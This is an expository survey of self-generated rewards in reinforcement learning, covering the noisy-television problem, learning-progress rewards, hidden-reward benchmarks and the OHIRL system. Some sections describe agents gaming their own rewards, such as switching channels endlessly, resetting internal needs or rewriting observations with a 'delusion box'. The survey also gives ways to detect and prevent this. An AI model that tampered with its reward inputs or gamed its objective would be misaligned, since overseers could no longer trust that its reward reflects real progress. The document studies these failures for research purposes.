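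TRC2's main objective is ordinary next-token training, in which the model learns to predict the next word or piece of a word in existing text. TRC2 has no policy that seeks out learning progress. The errors of the predictor and critic enter the training objective with a weight of 0.1 each, and the program prevents these errors from changing the layers whose states the predictor and critic read. The self-generated reward therefore affects the language model only through the choice of memories.

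When Khadangi removed the memory system, average forgetting rose from 0.44 to 0.76, on a scale where 0 means no forgetting. The full model was slightly worse at predicting the last collection of text, so remembering the earlier ones involved a trade-off. But removing the memory system also removed retrieval and the replay of old text, either of which could account for most of the benefit. Testing whether the surprise score is a good way to choose memories would require comparing it with a memory of the same size that stores states at random.

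## How a self-generated reward goes wrong, and the repairs

A learner can earn plenty of self-generated reward while doing nothing useful, as SAIL did by staring at the toy and the crab robot did by never moving. The reward can also fall to zero while much of the environment is still unexplored. The reward alone doesn't reveal either problem, so an observer has to track something else, such as where the learner goes or whether its predictions are still improving.

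### The noisy television

A prediction can be wrong because the learner lacks experience (epistemic uncertainty) or because the outcome is random (aleatoric uncertainty). A learner rewarded for raw prediction error is rewarded for both kinds of error, a flaw Schmidhuber identified in 1991.

Its usual name, the noisy television problem, comes from a later experiment. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues trained agents in 54 simulated environments with prediction error as their only reward. One environment was a maze with a television whose picture the agent could change. According to *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018), the agent learned to switch channels forever instead of moving. Burda and colleagues concluded that an agent that is the source of randomness can reward itself without making progress. The noisy television has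 since become a standard test for new rewards.

An observer would see the reward stay high while the agent's predictions stop improving and it stops reaching new places.

One repair, as in the maze with colour-changing walls, is to use features from a network that predicts the agent's actions, which tend to leave out whatever the agent can't affect. Belikov considers this an easy workaround. Another repair estimates how random each outcome is and subtracts that from the error:

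b = ‖s′ − ŝ′‖² − λσ²

Here σ² is the estimated variance of the outcome and λ sets how much of it to subtract. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) tested this in a grid world where one action filled about half of the next observation with random numbers. The subtraction made little difference to exploration when there was no noise. With the noise, agents rewarded with the raw error visited far fewer places, while those with the subtraction were almost unaffected.

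### Rewarding improvement instead of error

Learning progress avoids the need to measure randomness separately, because predictions of pure noise can't keep getting better. One version compares the probability the model gives to an event before and after training on it:

r = log p(s′ | after the update) − log p(s′ | before the update)

Suppose a robot can look at either of two lamps. One is always red, and the other is red or blue at random. For each lamp, the robot's program estimates the probability of a colour as the number of times it has appeared plus 1, divided by the total sightings plus 2. The first time the always-red lamp is seen, its estimated probability of red rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The surprise of seeing red falls from 1.00 to 0.58 bits, so the progress is 0.42 bits.

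To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the random lamp happens to alternate between red and blue. The program tracks only frequencies, so it can't exploit the pattern.

| Reward, in bits | Visit 1 | Visit 2 | Visit 10 | Visit 100 | Total for 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise, steady lamp | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 6.7 |
| Surprise, random lamp | 1.00 | 1.58 | 1.14 | 1.01 | 103.0 |
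| Progress, steady lamp | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 1.0 |
| Progress on the same sighting, random lamp | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 5.7 |
| Progress averaged over both colours, random lamp | −0.08 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.0 |

Surprise gives the robot about one bit of reward per look at the random lamp, for as long as it keeps looking. Progress gives far less, but the simple version still gives more reward for the random lamp, by 5.7 bits to 1.0. Training on a sighting makes the model assign it a higher probability, even if it was pure chance, so the model appears to have improved. The last row instead measures how well the model predicts the lamp on average, so the gains and losses cancel.

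The robot can't compute the last row directly, because it doesn't know the lamp's true odds. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) describes learning progress as zero for pure noise, which is true on average but not for a single sighting. It also shows that in-context learners, networks that adapt to recent input without changing their weights, can't in general use their ordinary prediction errors as the reward. The formula requires the model to predict again something it has already seen. *Subjective functions* (2025) names noisy error as the main difficulty with cameras and other rich sensors.

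### Comparing the error with an expected error

Hou, An and Du, in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, address the single-sighting problem with a second network. Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring, retrains a next-observation predictor at intervals. The second network, g, learns how large the previous version's error tended to be after each observation o and action a. The reward is

r = g(o, a) − log(error of the current predictor)

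where the error is the mean squared difference between the predicted and actual observation, and g forecasts its logarithm. If the old predictor typically had an error of 0.20 at a doorway and the new one has 0.10, the reward is ln 2 = 0.69. At a noisy screen, the old and new errors are about the same, so the rewards average out near zero. For a simplified case with Gaussian noise, Hou and colleagues prove that the averaged reward is zero when the model has learned nothing. Without the averaging, the reward can be negative even when the model has learned something.

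On a set of handwritten digits, the new reward faded after about 150 steps, whether the images changed predictably or randomly. The noise-subtracting reward took about 400 steps to fade, and for a time it was higher for random changes, so an agent would have preferred the random images during that period.

A harder test used a simulated car in a valley. At any time, the agent could use an extra control that froze the car and replaced its observation with random numbers. The table gives the share of possible states each method visited, averaged over five runs.

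| Reward | Without noise | With noise on demand |
|---|---|---|
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among several predictors | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Distance from states seen in the same episode | 82.2% | 53.5% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Error minus estimated noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Error on features that predict the agent's actions | 90.9% | 12.8% |

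Noise hurt Learning Progress Monitoring the least, but its lead over disagreement is small compared with the variation between runs. Without noise, it explored less than several other methods. Adding noise took the action-based features from nearly the best result to the worst, probably because the agent's own actions caused the noise here. The workaround Belikov recommends therefore doesn't cover a television with a remote control. Subtracting estimated noise did poorly even without noise, so its success in the grid world may depend on the environment or the tuning.

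In a three-room maze, agents with the new reward visited an average of 1,434 of the 2,176 places when one wall showed random pixels, and 1,340 when an action triggered random images. The distance-based reward did slightly better than the new one in the maze without noise. On Atari games, the agents also trained on the game score. Adding noise to *Space Invaders* reduced the new method's score by 3.9%, while the method that scored best without noise lost its entire score.

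Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, start from a broader aim, which is that each update should reduce the model's error on everything the agent has experienced so far. Checking this directly would mean going over the whole past after every step. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, though, the changes in error for any one experience cancel, as changes in value did along a route. Each experience then contributes its error at the time of the visit minus its error at the end of training. Nobody knows the final error in advance, so a second network φ estimates it:

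r = e(s, a) − φ(s, a)

Here e is the model's present error, and φ learns to predict the error that remains just after each update. Bhaskara and Wang call φ a critic, although it predicts error rather than reward. Setting φ to zero gives the old reward for raw error. Replacing φ with the error after a single update gives one-step learning progress, which favoured the random lamp.

The test used a 30-by-30 grid in which every cell showed a pattern of 200 black or white pixels. In the left half, each cell's pattern stayed the same. In the right half, the pattern changed at random on every visit, so the model's error there could not fall below about 7.07. The agent started on the noisy side of the boundary and had 35,000 steps. The table shows the model's final error on the left half, averaged over five runs, and how much of the last 5,000 steps the agent spent there.

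| Reward | Final error | Time in the learnable half |
|---|---|---|
| Raw prediction error | 7.11 | about 0% |
| Random network distillation on the pixels | 6.84 | 1% |
| Visit count | 5.59 | 59% |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 | 32% |
| None (random actions) | 2.35 | 43% |
| Random network distillation on the position | 2.22 | 53% |
| Curiosity-Critic with a lookup table for φ | 1.91 | 32% |
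| Curiosity-Critic with a network for φ | 1.86 | 71% |
| Curiosity-Critic given the true noise level | 1.74 | 95% |

Rewarding one-step progress did worse than giving no reward, as the lamp example suggests. Random actions did well because the grid had no walls, and Bhaskara and Wang expect them to do much worse in a maze.

Their explanation, that visit counts did poorly because the agent wasted time on noisy cells, can't be complete. The counting agent spent more time in the learnable half than the random agent did, yet ended with over twice the error. The lookup-table version spent only 32% of its late steps there and came second among the methods without inside knowledge. Time spent near learnable material is therefore only a rough sign of how well an agent is learning, and testing its predictions is a better check.

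The method also has trouble telling noise from something the model learns very slowly, because φ trains on the error left after an update. In the experiment, φ rose on learnable cells too for about the first 500 steps. That did little harm in a grid of 900 cells, but Bhaskara and Wang have not yet tried the method in a larger environment.

### When the world keeps changing

Error doesn't always fall when a learner is doing well. In the simplest problem tested by Linke and colleagues, two of the four signals were noise around a fixed average, one never changed, and one drifted. A good learner samples all four at first, soon drops the constant one, drops the noisy ones once it has learned their averages, and spends most of its time on the drifting one.

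With predictors that learned at a fixed rate, rewarding squared error or its change from one step to the next led the agent to the wrong choices. Rewards based on a running average of recent errors or on the variance of a predictor's estimates led it to the drifting signal, but only with suitable settings. A well-known measure of learning progress compares the average squared error in two overlapping time windows. Linke and colleagues tried 12 combinations of window length and overlap, and only one produced the right behaviour. Most of the others led the agent to choose evenly or to favour noise. Slower predictors made this reward work better but predicted less accurately.

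A reward for changes in the estimate also needs predictors that learn more slowly when the signal is noisy. With a fixed learning rate of 0.25, a random reading that differs from the estimate by 1 produces a reward of 0.25, even on the thousandth visit. Linke and colleagues therefore used Autostep, which lowers a predictor's learning rate when its errors keep switching sign and raises it when they stay the same sign. Errors on a noisy signal switch sign often, so the rate drops. If it drops to 0.001, the same reading produces a reward of only 0.001. Errors on a drifting signal tend to stay the same sign for a while, so the rate and the reward stay high.

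With Autostep, rewarding the change in the estimate gave the lowest overall error, 0.108, compared with 0.292 for rewarding squared error. Two other rewards came close, at 0.109 and 0.110. On a harder problem with eight signals, rewarding the change in the estimate clearly beat every other reward, as well as random choice. With two of the other rewards, the agent did worse than random because it sampled one jumpy signal almost all the time.

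The window-based measure of learning progress failed at every setting once the predictors adjusted their own learning rates. This is probably because a predictor that keeps up with a drifting signal has a fairly constant error, so it appears to make no progress even though it is still learning.

These comparisons tested each reward with the best settings found for it. Linke and colleagues ran more than 50,000 configurations 200 times each and picked the settings with the lowest true error, which the learner never observes. A robot with one lifetime and no external feedback would have to guess which settings to use.

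### Interest that dies everywhere

A reward that fades with learning disappears once the learner can predict everything within reach. That is fine if the learner has mastered its whole world, but it is a failure if the learner knows only the part it has visited, or if nothing keeps its skills in use afterwards.

*An Emergent Framework for Self-Motivation in Developmental Robotics* (Marshall, Blank and Meeden, 2004) describes a simulated robot whose interest grew and then disappeared. The robot stood at the centre of a circular arena and could only turn, while a second robot drove along the wall. A network predicted the next camera image, and the program found the centre of the region that was brighter than predicted. The robot received a reward of 1 if this centre had moved towards the middle of the view since the last step, and −1 if it had moved away. The formula therefore rewarded the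 robot for turning towards whatever it had failed to predict, without referring to the other robot.

In a representative run, the robot's score for tracking the other robot rose from about 0.50 to above 0.80 within 40 trials and peaked at about 0.87 on trial 44. A hand-written program for the task scored 0.92. Robots that received external reward for centring the other robot reached a high score within 10 trials, so learning from the self-generated reward was slower but led to a nearly equal score.

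Tracking declined after about trial 60, never recovered, and was still declining at trial 2,000. As the network's predictions slowly improved, the robot had fewer errors to follow. Marshall and colleagues regard this as a possible model of habituation. They expect that in a richer environment the robot would have turned to something else, but their arena was too simple to test this.

A learner that is losing interest has a reward near zero and behaves aimlessly or freezes. An observer can check whether it has mastered its surroundings or become bored too early by putting it somewhere unfamiliar and seeing whether its predictions are still accurate. The program in this experiment made the robot's movements random whenever its predictions were perfect. Random movement helps in a small arena but is unlikely to get a robot through a long sequence of rooms. Letting novelty recover with time, as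 in Stanley's equation, gives the robot a reason to look again at what it has already seen. Belikov suggests changing the world instead, by adding competitors that also learn or by having a program keep generating new environments.

### Frontiers the learner forgets

A learner can use up the reward along a route before it has explored the places at the end. Suppose an agent starts between two long corridors. It explores half of the left one, then wanders into the right one by chance and explores it to the end. The other half of the left corridor is still new, but the places that lead to it are not, so the agent no longer earns a reward for visiting them. The critic also predicts less reward from those places than it once did, and after long training on the right corridor, the agent's neural network may no longer produce the moves that took it down the left one.

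A map of visits would show heavily visited paths that end at areas that stay unvisited. One repair is to reset the novelty memory at the start of each episode, so that the left corridor gives reward again. Ecoffet and colleagues, who named this failure detachment in 2019, used a more direct repair. Their system, Go-Explore, keeps a list of places it has reached, returns to one without exploring on the way, and explores from there. It averaged over 43,000 points in *Montezuma's Revenge*, almost four times the previous best. In a simulator, such a system can return by restoring a saved state, but a physical robot has to travel back, so it needs a reliable way to retrace its route.

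### Novelty rescaled within each batch

Many programs collect a batch of episodes, compute a novelty score for each, and rescale the scores before training. Belikov warns that if the rescaling uses only the current batch, the reward can keep ranking episodes even after real variety has shrunk.

Rescaling novelty scores can make a learner train as hard on trivial differences as on large ones. Suppose four episodes have scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation gives −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Later in training, the agent does nearly the same thing every time, and the scores are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. Rescaling them gives the same four values as before, so the reward curve looks steady.

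A designer should record the raw scores and the number of distinct places visited, because both reveal the problem. The repair is to keep the same scale across batches, such as one fixed early in training. A running average is a partial repair, because it also shrinks over time, but more slowly. Belikov relies on argument, and an experiment comparing a fixed scale with a batch scale would show how much this matters in practice.

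Belikov describes a related fault in rewards that measure how well the current state and action predict the next state, compared with other states from the same batch. All episodes in a batch share its variety, so no episode earns more for adding to it, and an episode can raise its score only by being more predictable. The agent may then settle into a few states that are easy to predict.

### Agents that can alter their own inputs

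The agent with the television remote could change what it saw on only one screen. In 2011, Ring and Orseau analysed idealised agents with a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite all of its observations. Agents that sought reward, a goal or correct predictions had reason to use the box, since it could produce whatever observations scored best. Only an agent that sought knowledge behaved as intended, because it could learn nothing about the world from observations it had written itself.

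The result supports rewarding learning rather than any particular kind of input, but it concerns ideal reasoners. In a real system, the predictor may lack information about what the policy will write next. An agent might then endlessly generate simple new patterns and earn a reward for learning each one.

Tampering can also target the agent's internal state. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) studies a reward built from four artificial needs, for viewing, picking up, dropping and switching things. Each need h starts at 0.5, can grow with time and shrinks when the agent does the matching thing. The reward is the fall in a total drive:

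r = V(before) − V(after), where V = Σ wₖhₖ²

and the weights w are chosen by a search. With all four weights at 1, the drive starts at 4 × 0.25 = 1. Satisfying one need completely earns 0.25. An agent that could reset all its needs to zero would earn 1 on the first step, and because the rewards telescope, no sequence of viewing, carrying and switching could earn more over the whole episode. Once such a reset exists, the reward gives the agent no reason to touch anything. The same cap limits the damage, since a task worth more than 1 would still be worth doing.

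An observer could detect tampering by comparing the agent's inputs with a record from a sensor the agent can't reach. A jump in reward with no matching event in that record would suggest tampering. The repair is the separation Barto describes, which places the reward machinery and its inputs outside the learning component's control. A robot that learns by moving its own camera can never fully achieve that separation.

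### Learnable trivia

Even a perfect estimate of learning progress does not measure whether the thing learned is worth knowing. A robot rewarded for learning progress could learn the wallpaper patterns in every room of a building before it learned to open a door. In Curiosity-Critic's own test, the learnable half of the grid consisted of meaningless pixel patterns, and the method succeeded by getting the agent to memorise them. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026), which proposes another stand-in for learning progress, also tests on a group of image classes that combine visually unrelated pictures, which a network can do little except memorise.

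Belikov calls a similar failure "camping on a toy". Each throw of a fair die gives ln 6 (about 1.8) nats of information, so an agent rewarded for information about the present state of the world could throw it forever. A reward for learning progress would fade, because the agent would soon learn the die's rules. But a toy with thousands of settings, each with a different predictable effect, could occupy an agent with that reward for a very long time.

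The sign of this problem is that the agent's model keeps improving while its range of activities stays narrow. Belikov doubts that any change to the agent can solve the problem for information-based rewards, and proposes giving the agent a limited supply of energy. Each action uses energy, food restores it, and a tired agent moves more weakly and less accurately. An agent that values control over its surroundings would then have to leave the toy to eat, even though eating itself earns no reward. Other agents could also disturb the camper or compete for the toy, but this would not help if each agent stayed with its own toy.

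Belikov has proposed experiments to test these ideas but reports no results. Even if the energy limit works, it only prevents an agent from playing without stopping to eat. An agent that alternates between eating and playing with its toy would still satisfy the limit.

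## Testing for useful behaviour while the external reward is withheld

To run a hidden-reward test in the hallway example, the engineer would let the robot drive around using only its first-visit reward, record how long it takes to reach the dock, and keep those times out of the training program.

### Running the test

The engineer first fixes the reward formula, its settings and the length of training. A separate program should record the score throughout training, because a self-generated reward can keep rising while the score falls. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) found this with language models. The engineer repeats the run from several random starting points and reports every result.

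Some tests score the agent's behaviour without further training. Others add a short second phase of training on the external reward, then score the agent. *The Laplacian Keyboard* (2026) describes this as M steps of interaction without a reward, followed by N steps in which the agent must solve tasks set by reward functions, with N much smaller than M. A test with a second phase can show that a self-generated reward reduces the external feedback an agent needs, but not that it removes the need entirely.

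### How information about the task leaks in

Even with the external reward switched off, the agent may receive a signal when a run ends. Suppose a game-playing agent gets a reward of 1 on every step, whatever it does, with a discount factor of 0.99. Staying alive forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. If the critic treats death as the end of all reward, dying is worth 0, so the agent learns to survive. With a constant negative reward, it would try to die as soon as possible. In their study of 54 environments, Burda and colleagues point out that learning to survive is enough for a high score in *Breakout*, where the player keeps a ball in play to knock out bricks.

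Burda and colleagues therefore removed the signal. Their critic kept predicting reward across deaths, so in the example above, life after a death would still be worth 100. *Fast Task Inference with Variational Intrinsic Successor Features* (2019) kept the signal and added a "do not die" baseline, an agent that receives a small constant reward. A more elaborate reward has to beat this baseline before the score can be credited to its design.

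Resets also carry information. When an agent dies in an Atari game, the game returns to its opening, which the agent has seen many times and can predict well. Burda and colleagues found that their curious agents avoided dying for this reason, even when they received no end-of-run signal. Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, add that a reset can refill used-up resources or rescue an agent from a bad situation. A robot in a real building gets this help only if somebody carries it back to the start.

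The choice of sensors also matters. A simulated robot that receives exact coordinates starts with a description of its world that a person designed, while a robot with a camera has to work one out from images. *URLB* (Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021) found that, on twelve simulated robot tasks, most methods lost 20 to 50% of their performance when they learned from images instead. Many Atari games also display the score on screen, so an agent can see the score change even when it receives no reward for it.

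External reward can leak in through tuning, which is easy to miss because tuning happens before the reported runs. Laskin and colleagues tried a grid of settings for each method and kept the ones that performed best, as Linke and colleagues had done in their comparison. Meinert and colleagues also treat tuning over complete lifetimes as a leak.

*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* shows a failure that this kind of selection can miss. Two searched rewards performed indistinguishably on the tasks used to select them. When the researchers added a reset action that was absent during the search, learning with the searched reward collapsed, and the agents did worse than agents trained on the task reward alone. Choosing the settings on one group of environments and scoring on another would catch some of these failures if the second group differs in relevant ways.

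### Which baselines to include

A hidden score is hard to interpret without other agents' scores to compare it with. The table lists the most useful comparisons and what it would mean if the new reward did no better than each.

| Baseline | Meaning of an equal score |
|---|---|
| Random policy | Training has added nothing to chance |
| Zero reward | The score comes from the learning program or its starting point |
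| Constant reward with an end-of-run signal | Surviving, or ending the run quickly, is enough |
| Shuffled reward | It makes no difference which actions earn the reward |
| Prediction error | The new formula adds nothing to plain curiosity |
| True external reward | The self-generated reward works as well as external feedback on this task |

A zero-reward agent can behave differently from a random one. If all its value estimates stay at zero, it may keep choosing the first action on its list. In CartPole, a standard task in which a cart moves left or right to balance a pole, always pushing the same way topples the pole in about nine steps, while random pushes usually keep it up for around 20. An agent that lasted 20 steps would therefore beat the zero-reward baseline but do no better than random pushing.

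### Curiosity in 54 environments

The study by Burda and colleagues was the first large test in which the external reward was hidden from the agents. Its 54 environments were 48 Atari games, *Super Mario Bros.*, a two-player version of *Pong*, two simulated robots and two mazes. The agents' only reward was the error in predicting the next observation. The program usually compressed each observation into a shorter list of features before making the prediction.

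Curious agents scored higher than random ones in 75% of the Atari games when they used features from a network trained to identify the agent's actions, and in 70% when the network's weights were random and fixed. Predicting the raw pixels worked badly everywhere. Outscoring a random agent is a weak test, but in some games the curious agents did about as well as agents trained on the game score. In others, such as *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, they did worse than random agents.

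Outside Atari, the curious agent found 11 levels of *Super Mario Bros.*, discovered secret rooms and defeated bosses. This took a lot of experience. The best run used 2,048 copies of the game in parallel, and runs with 128 copies got much less far. A simulated four-legged robot began to move in a way that resembled walking, which Merrick's crab never did. Another robot learned to hit two balls with a paddle. When two curious agents played *Pong* against each other, their rallies grew so long that they broke the game's emulator.

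Burda and colleagues also tested whether the skills carried over to new levels. They trained an agent on the first level of *Super Mario Bros.*, then continued training it on a later one, with curiosity as its only reward throughout. Earlier training helped with either set of features when both levels were set in daylight, but only with the features trained to identify actions when the new level was set at night. The random features had done nearly as well in Atari, so testing only in the training environments would have missed most of this difference.

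### Why many games favour novelty seekers

In *Breakout*, the pattern of bricks becomes less familiar the longer the agent keeps knocking them out, and every brick also earns points. Losing all its lives brings back the original wall, which the agent can predict easily. Rewarding curiosity therefore encourages almost the same behaviour as rewarding the score.

Burda and colleagues suggest that this is common because game designers, who have to keep curious people interested, arrange levels to guide players through the task. Players usually need some skill to reach new places and events, and failure returns them to something familiar.

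Success across many games is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the games are all designed so that reaching something new usually means making progress. In a warehouse, the fact that a robot hasn't seen a shelf before doesn't suggest that the shelf holds the right parcel. Some useful jobs, such as keeping a machine at a steady temperature, consist largely of preventing anything new from happening.

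### The 2021 benchmark

Laskin and colleagues built the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark (URLB) to compare methods that had previously used different tasks and learning algorithms. It simulates a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a robot arm, each with four tasks. The walker, for example, has to stand, walk, run and flip.

In tests by Laskin and colleagues, an agent first practises for up to two million steps with a self-generated reward, then trains on one task for 100,000 steps with the external reward. They express its score as a percentage of what a standard algorithm achieves after two million steps with the external reward. An agent that scores 100% has matched that algorithm with a twentieth as much training on the external reward.

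One study tested eight methods, including prediction error, random network distillation and disagreement among predictors, with ten runs per task. The best reached 40 to 70%. When agents received coordinates, those that started the second phase from random weights did about as well as those trained with most of the methods, so two million steps of practice often brought little benefit. Practice helped more when agents learned from images, probably because it taught them to interpret the images.

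More practice didn't reliably help, either. In 9 of 18 comparisons, later performance stayed the same or got worse as the reward-free phase grew longer. Laskin and colleagues considered this perhaps the biggest drawback of the methods they tested, since unlimited practice without supervision is supposed to be their main attraction.

A year later, *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2022) reported nearly optimal results from images, using agents that learned a model of their environment during practice. The paper notes that the practice and test environments are almost identical, which makes it easier to learn in advance how they work. Practice still helped on a second benchmark with visual differences and disturbances, but both benchmarks leave out much of what makes real robotics difficult.

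### Reward-free pretraining in 2025 and 2026

Some recent methods aim to remove the second training phase. The agent learns in advance where each of many policies would take it, and a user can then specify a task without retraining the agent. *DT-JEPA* (2026) lists several such approaches, including forward-backward representations, which estimate how often a policy will visit each state, with later visits counting for less. A robot that goes straight from the hallway to the dock arrives on its second move, so its discounted number of visits to the dock is 0.9. If an engineer later offers a reward of 10 there, the program can calculate that the policy is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 without driving the robot again.

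*BFM-Zero* (2025) applied this kind of training to a real humanoid robot. The user still has to specify a task, by giving a reward function, a pose to reach or a movement to follow, but the robot then attempts it without retraining. The training also used recordings of human movement to steer the robot towards human-like behaviour, so people supplied a good deal of information about which movements were worth learning.

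Methods like these can learn from stored data without rewards, so they don't necessarily need a self-generated reward to direct the agent. Pratticò, Novelli and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization*, work on the problem of directing it. They observe that an agent may discover many places during practice and still end up with a policy that stays in a small area, because novelty has worn off elsewhere. Their method, ROVER, judges the final policy by how evenly it spreads its time. In the simplest case, it minimizes

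J = Σₓ d(x)²

where d(x) is the share of discounted time the policy spends in state x. With four rooms, spending all the time in one gives J = 1, dividing it between two gives 0.5, and dividing it equally among all four gives 0.25. Unlike a novelty reward, this target doesn't change as the rooms become familiar.

The program has to estimate these shares with a learned model, which is unreliable in places the agent hasn't visited. ROVER assigns the uncertain part of each forecast to an imaginary "sink" state with its own penalty. When Pratticò and colleagues removed the sink and trained the model only on the latest batch of experience, the agent kept moving back and forth among the first few rooms. The full method covered simple navigation tasks more evenly than standard alternatives and gave the agent a better start on later tasks with rare rewards. The tests don't yet show that covering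 an environment evenly helps with more complicated skills.

The term "reward-free" can also be misleading. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) describes its training as completely reward-free, but the system learns from external feedback in the form of labels marking which of two actions or sequences is better. Malomgré and Simoens (2025), in *Mixture of Autoencoder Experts Guidance using Unlabeled and Incomplete Data for Exploration*, use an intrinsic reward that is highest when the agent's situation resembles those in an expert's demonstrations. With this reward alone, the agent reached expert-level performance on a hopping-robot task, which is less surprising given that the expert had shown it where to go.

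Meinert and colleagues list ten properties they want a continually learning agent to have. One is that the agent can acquire knowledge and skills before any reward makes them useful, then apply them once a reward does, within one uninterrupted life. They know of no published evaluation in which a single agent showed all ten.

### A reward built from recovery

*Online Reward-Punishment Learning from Fixed-Channel Perceptual Event Streams without Environment Rewards* (Li, June 2026) describes a more direct attempt to do without external reward, a system called OHIRL that creates its own rewards and punishments while it learns to act. At each step, the agent receives a packet of observations, which might include an image, its energy level and a pain reading, with nothing labelled good or bad.

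The first part of OHIRL is a predictor, a network that forecasts the next packet from the current packet and action. Subtracting the forecast from the actual packet gives a list of errors called the residual. Another network learns how residuals change from one step to the next.

A fixed formula, the evaluator, then turns a series of residuals into a score. If n₁ is the size of the first residual after an action and n_K the size of the last, the score is

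C = 1.35(n₁ − n_K) − 0.38 × (average of n₂ to n_K) − 0.75 × max(0, n_K − n₁)

The formula favours errors that shrink and penalizes errors that persist or grow. Suppose an action leads to residuals of size 1.0, 0.5 and 0.2. Its score is 1.08 − 0.13 − 0 = 0.95. In reverse order, the same residuals give a score of −1.08 − 0.29 − 0.60 = −1.97. OHIRL then subtracts the score for doing nothing from the same starting point, so an action earns a positive value only if it leads to a better recovery than waiting would. A real-world agent can't both act and wait at the same moment, so a simulator or a learned model has to supply the comparison.

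The evaluator can only score an action after its consequences occur. OHIRL therefore trains a reward model to predict that score from the current packet and the action. The policy learns from these predictions by a standard method, such as Q-learning, and the updates don't use the external reward.

Under this formula, an action whose consequences the agent predicts perfectly scores 0, while one that causes a brief shock can score 0.95, so the agent may prefer a disturbance it can recover from to no disturbance at all. If the predictor became perfect, every residual would be zero and the reward would disappear, as it does when the reward is ordinary prediction error.

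### CartPole and Taxi

Li tested OHIRL on two public tasks with the external reward hidden. In CartPole, the score is the number of steps before the pole falls or the run reaches its limit. In Taxi, the agent collects a passenger on a small grid and delivers them to a destination. It scores 20 for a delivery, −10 for an illegal pick-up or drop-off, and −1 for any other move. The table gives average scores over 30 runs.

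| Reward used in training | CartPole | Taxi |
|---|---|---|
| OHIRL | 243.2 | 7.2 |
| Prediction error | 80.8 | −1,263.3 |
| Random network distillation | 62.0 | −1,283.0 |
| Zero | 9.3 | −771.9 |

In Taxi, OHIRL delivered the passenger in 99.9% of attempts, and its score of 7.2 corresponds to about 13 ordinary moves before the delivery. The curious agents did worse than the agent with no reward. If their runs lasted the standard 200 moves without a delivery, a score of −1,263 means about 118 of those moves were illegal pick-ups or drop-offs. In CartPole, OHIRL clearly outperformed the other methods, but its results varied a lot between runs and averaged about half the usual limit of 500 steps.

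The agent may still have received some information about the tasks. Li's interface signals when a run ends, which in CartPole usually means that the pole has fallen and in Taxi can mean that the passenger has arrived. A constant positive reward would encourage the right behaviour in CartPole and the wrong behaviour in Taxi, so rewarding survival alone can't explain both results. Still, baselines with constant positive and constant negative rewards would show how much the end-of-run signal can contribute. Li also allows the program to decode facts from the observation. Taxi normally represents the whole situation as a single number, and recovering the positions of the taxi and passenger requires knowing how the number encodes them.

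CartPole also happens to suit the evaluator. A balanced pole moves little and predictably, while a falling one accelerates, so a preference for errors that shrink is likely to favour balance. It is less clear why the same preference should lead to efficient taxi journeys, so Taxi is the more interesting result to reproduce.

### Medicine, chili and an anaesthetic

Li designed another task to show that a reading such as pain has no fixed value. Each packet contains a two-by-two grid of binary cells and readings for pain, spice and other sensations. Medicine is beneficial when the top-left and bottom-right cells differ and harmful when they match. The other diagonal determines whether chili is beneficial. An anaesthetic reduces pain but has bad consequences later. The table shows the immediate changes, the value calculated after the consequences arrived, and the reward model's prediction.

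| Action | Relevant cells | Change in pain | Change in spice | Calculated value | Predicted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take medicine | differ | +0.23 | 0 | +0.92 | +0.87 |
| Take medicine | match | +0.23 | 0 | −1.63 | −1.61 |
| Eat chili | differ | +0.21 | +0.55 | +0.36 | +0.35 |
| Eat chili | match | +0.21 | +0.55 | −1.35 | −1.36 |
| Take anaesthetic | none | −0.32 | 0 | −0.92 | −0.91 |

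Medicine causes the same immediate pain in both cases, so the reward model has to use the grid to tell them apart. The reward model predicted the sign of the value correctly about 95% of the time. When the predictor, reward model and policy all learned together, the policy chose the best action 97.9% of the time, compared with 34.5% with shuffled values, 25% with zero reward and 0.6% with prediction error. An agent rewarded for reducing its immediate errors took the anaesthetic every time.

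A reference agent trained on the exact calculated values scored 100%. High accuracy on this task therefore mainly shows that OHIRL can learn to predict its own values and act on them, not that those values are good. CartPole and Taxi are better evidence of usefulness because other people defined success in those tasks.

In a separate experiment, Li replaced the evaluator's score with other training targets for the reward model. Across five groups of tasks with 30 runs each, the original system chose the best action 68.8% of the time. This fell to 41.3% when the target was the size of the prediction error, 25.3% when it was how predictable the changes in the residuals were, and 21.0% when it was how surprising those changes were. Shuffled scores gave 27.4%, and zero reward gave 20.7%. The evaluator therefore contributes something that the prediction networks don't.

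### Reversing the evaluator's sign

Li also changed the evaluator's weights to see which of them mattered. Three alternative sets still scored recovery as good and persistence as bad, and they gave the same top action as the original weights 92 to 94% of the time. Reversing the sign never gave the same top action.

The zero follows almost directly from the arithmetic. Reversing the sign turns 0.95 into −0.95 and −1.97 into 1.97, so the best action becomes the worst. The comparison is still useful because it shows where the agent's preferences come from. With the sign reversed, the same predictor, reward model and learning algorithm would work just as well, but would train an agent to prefer lasting disturbances. Li chose the direction, citing theories in which living things regulate themselves by returning to predictable states. Li describes the result as the absence of environment reward,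 not of internal evaluation.

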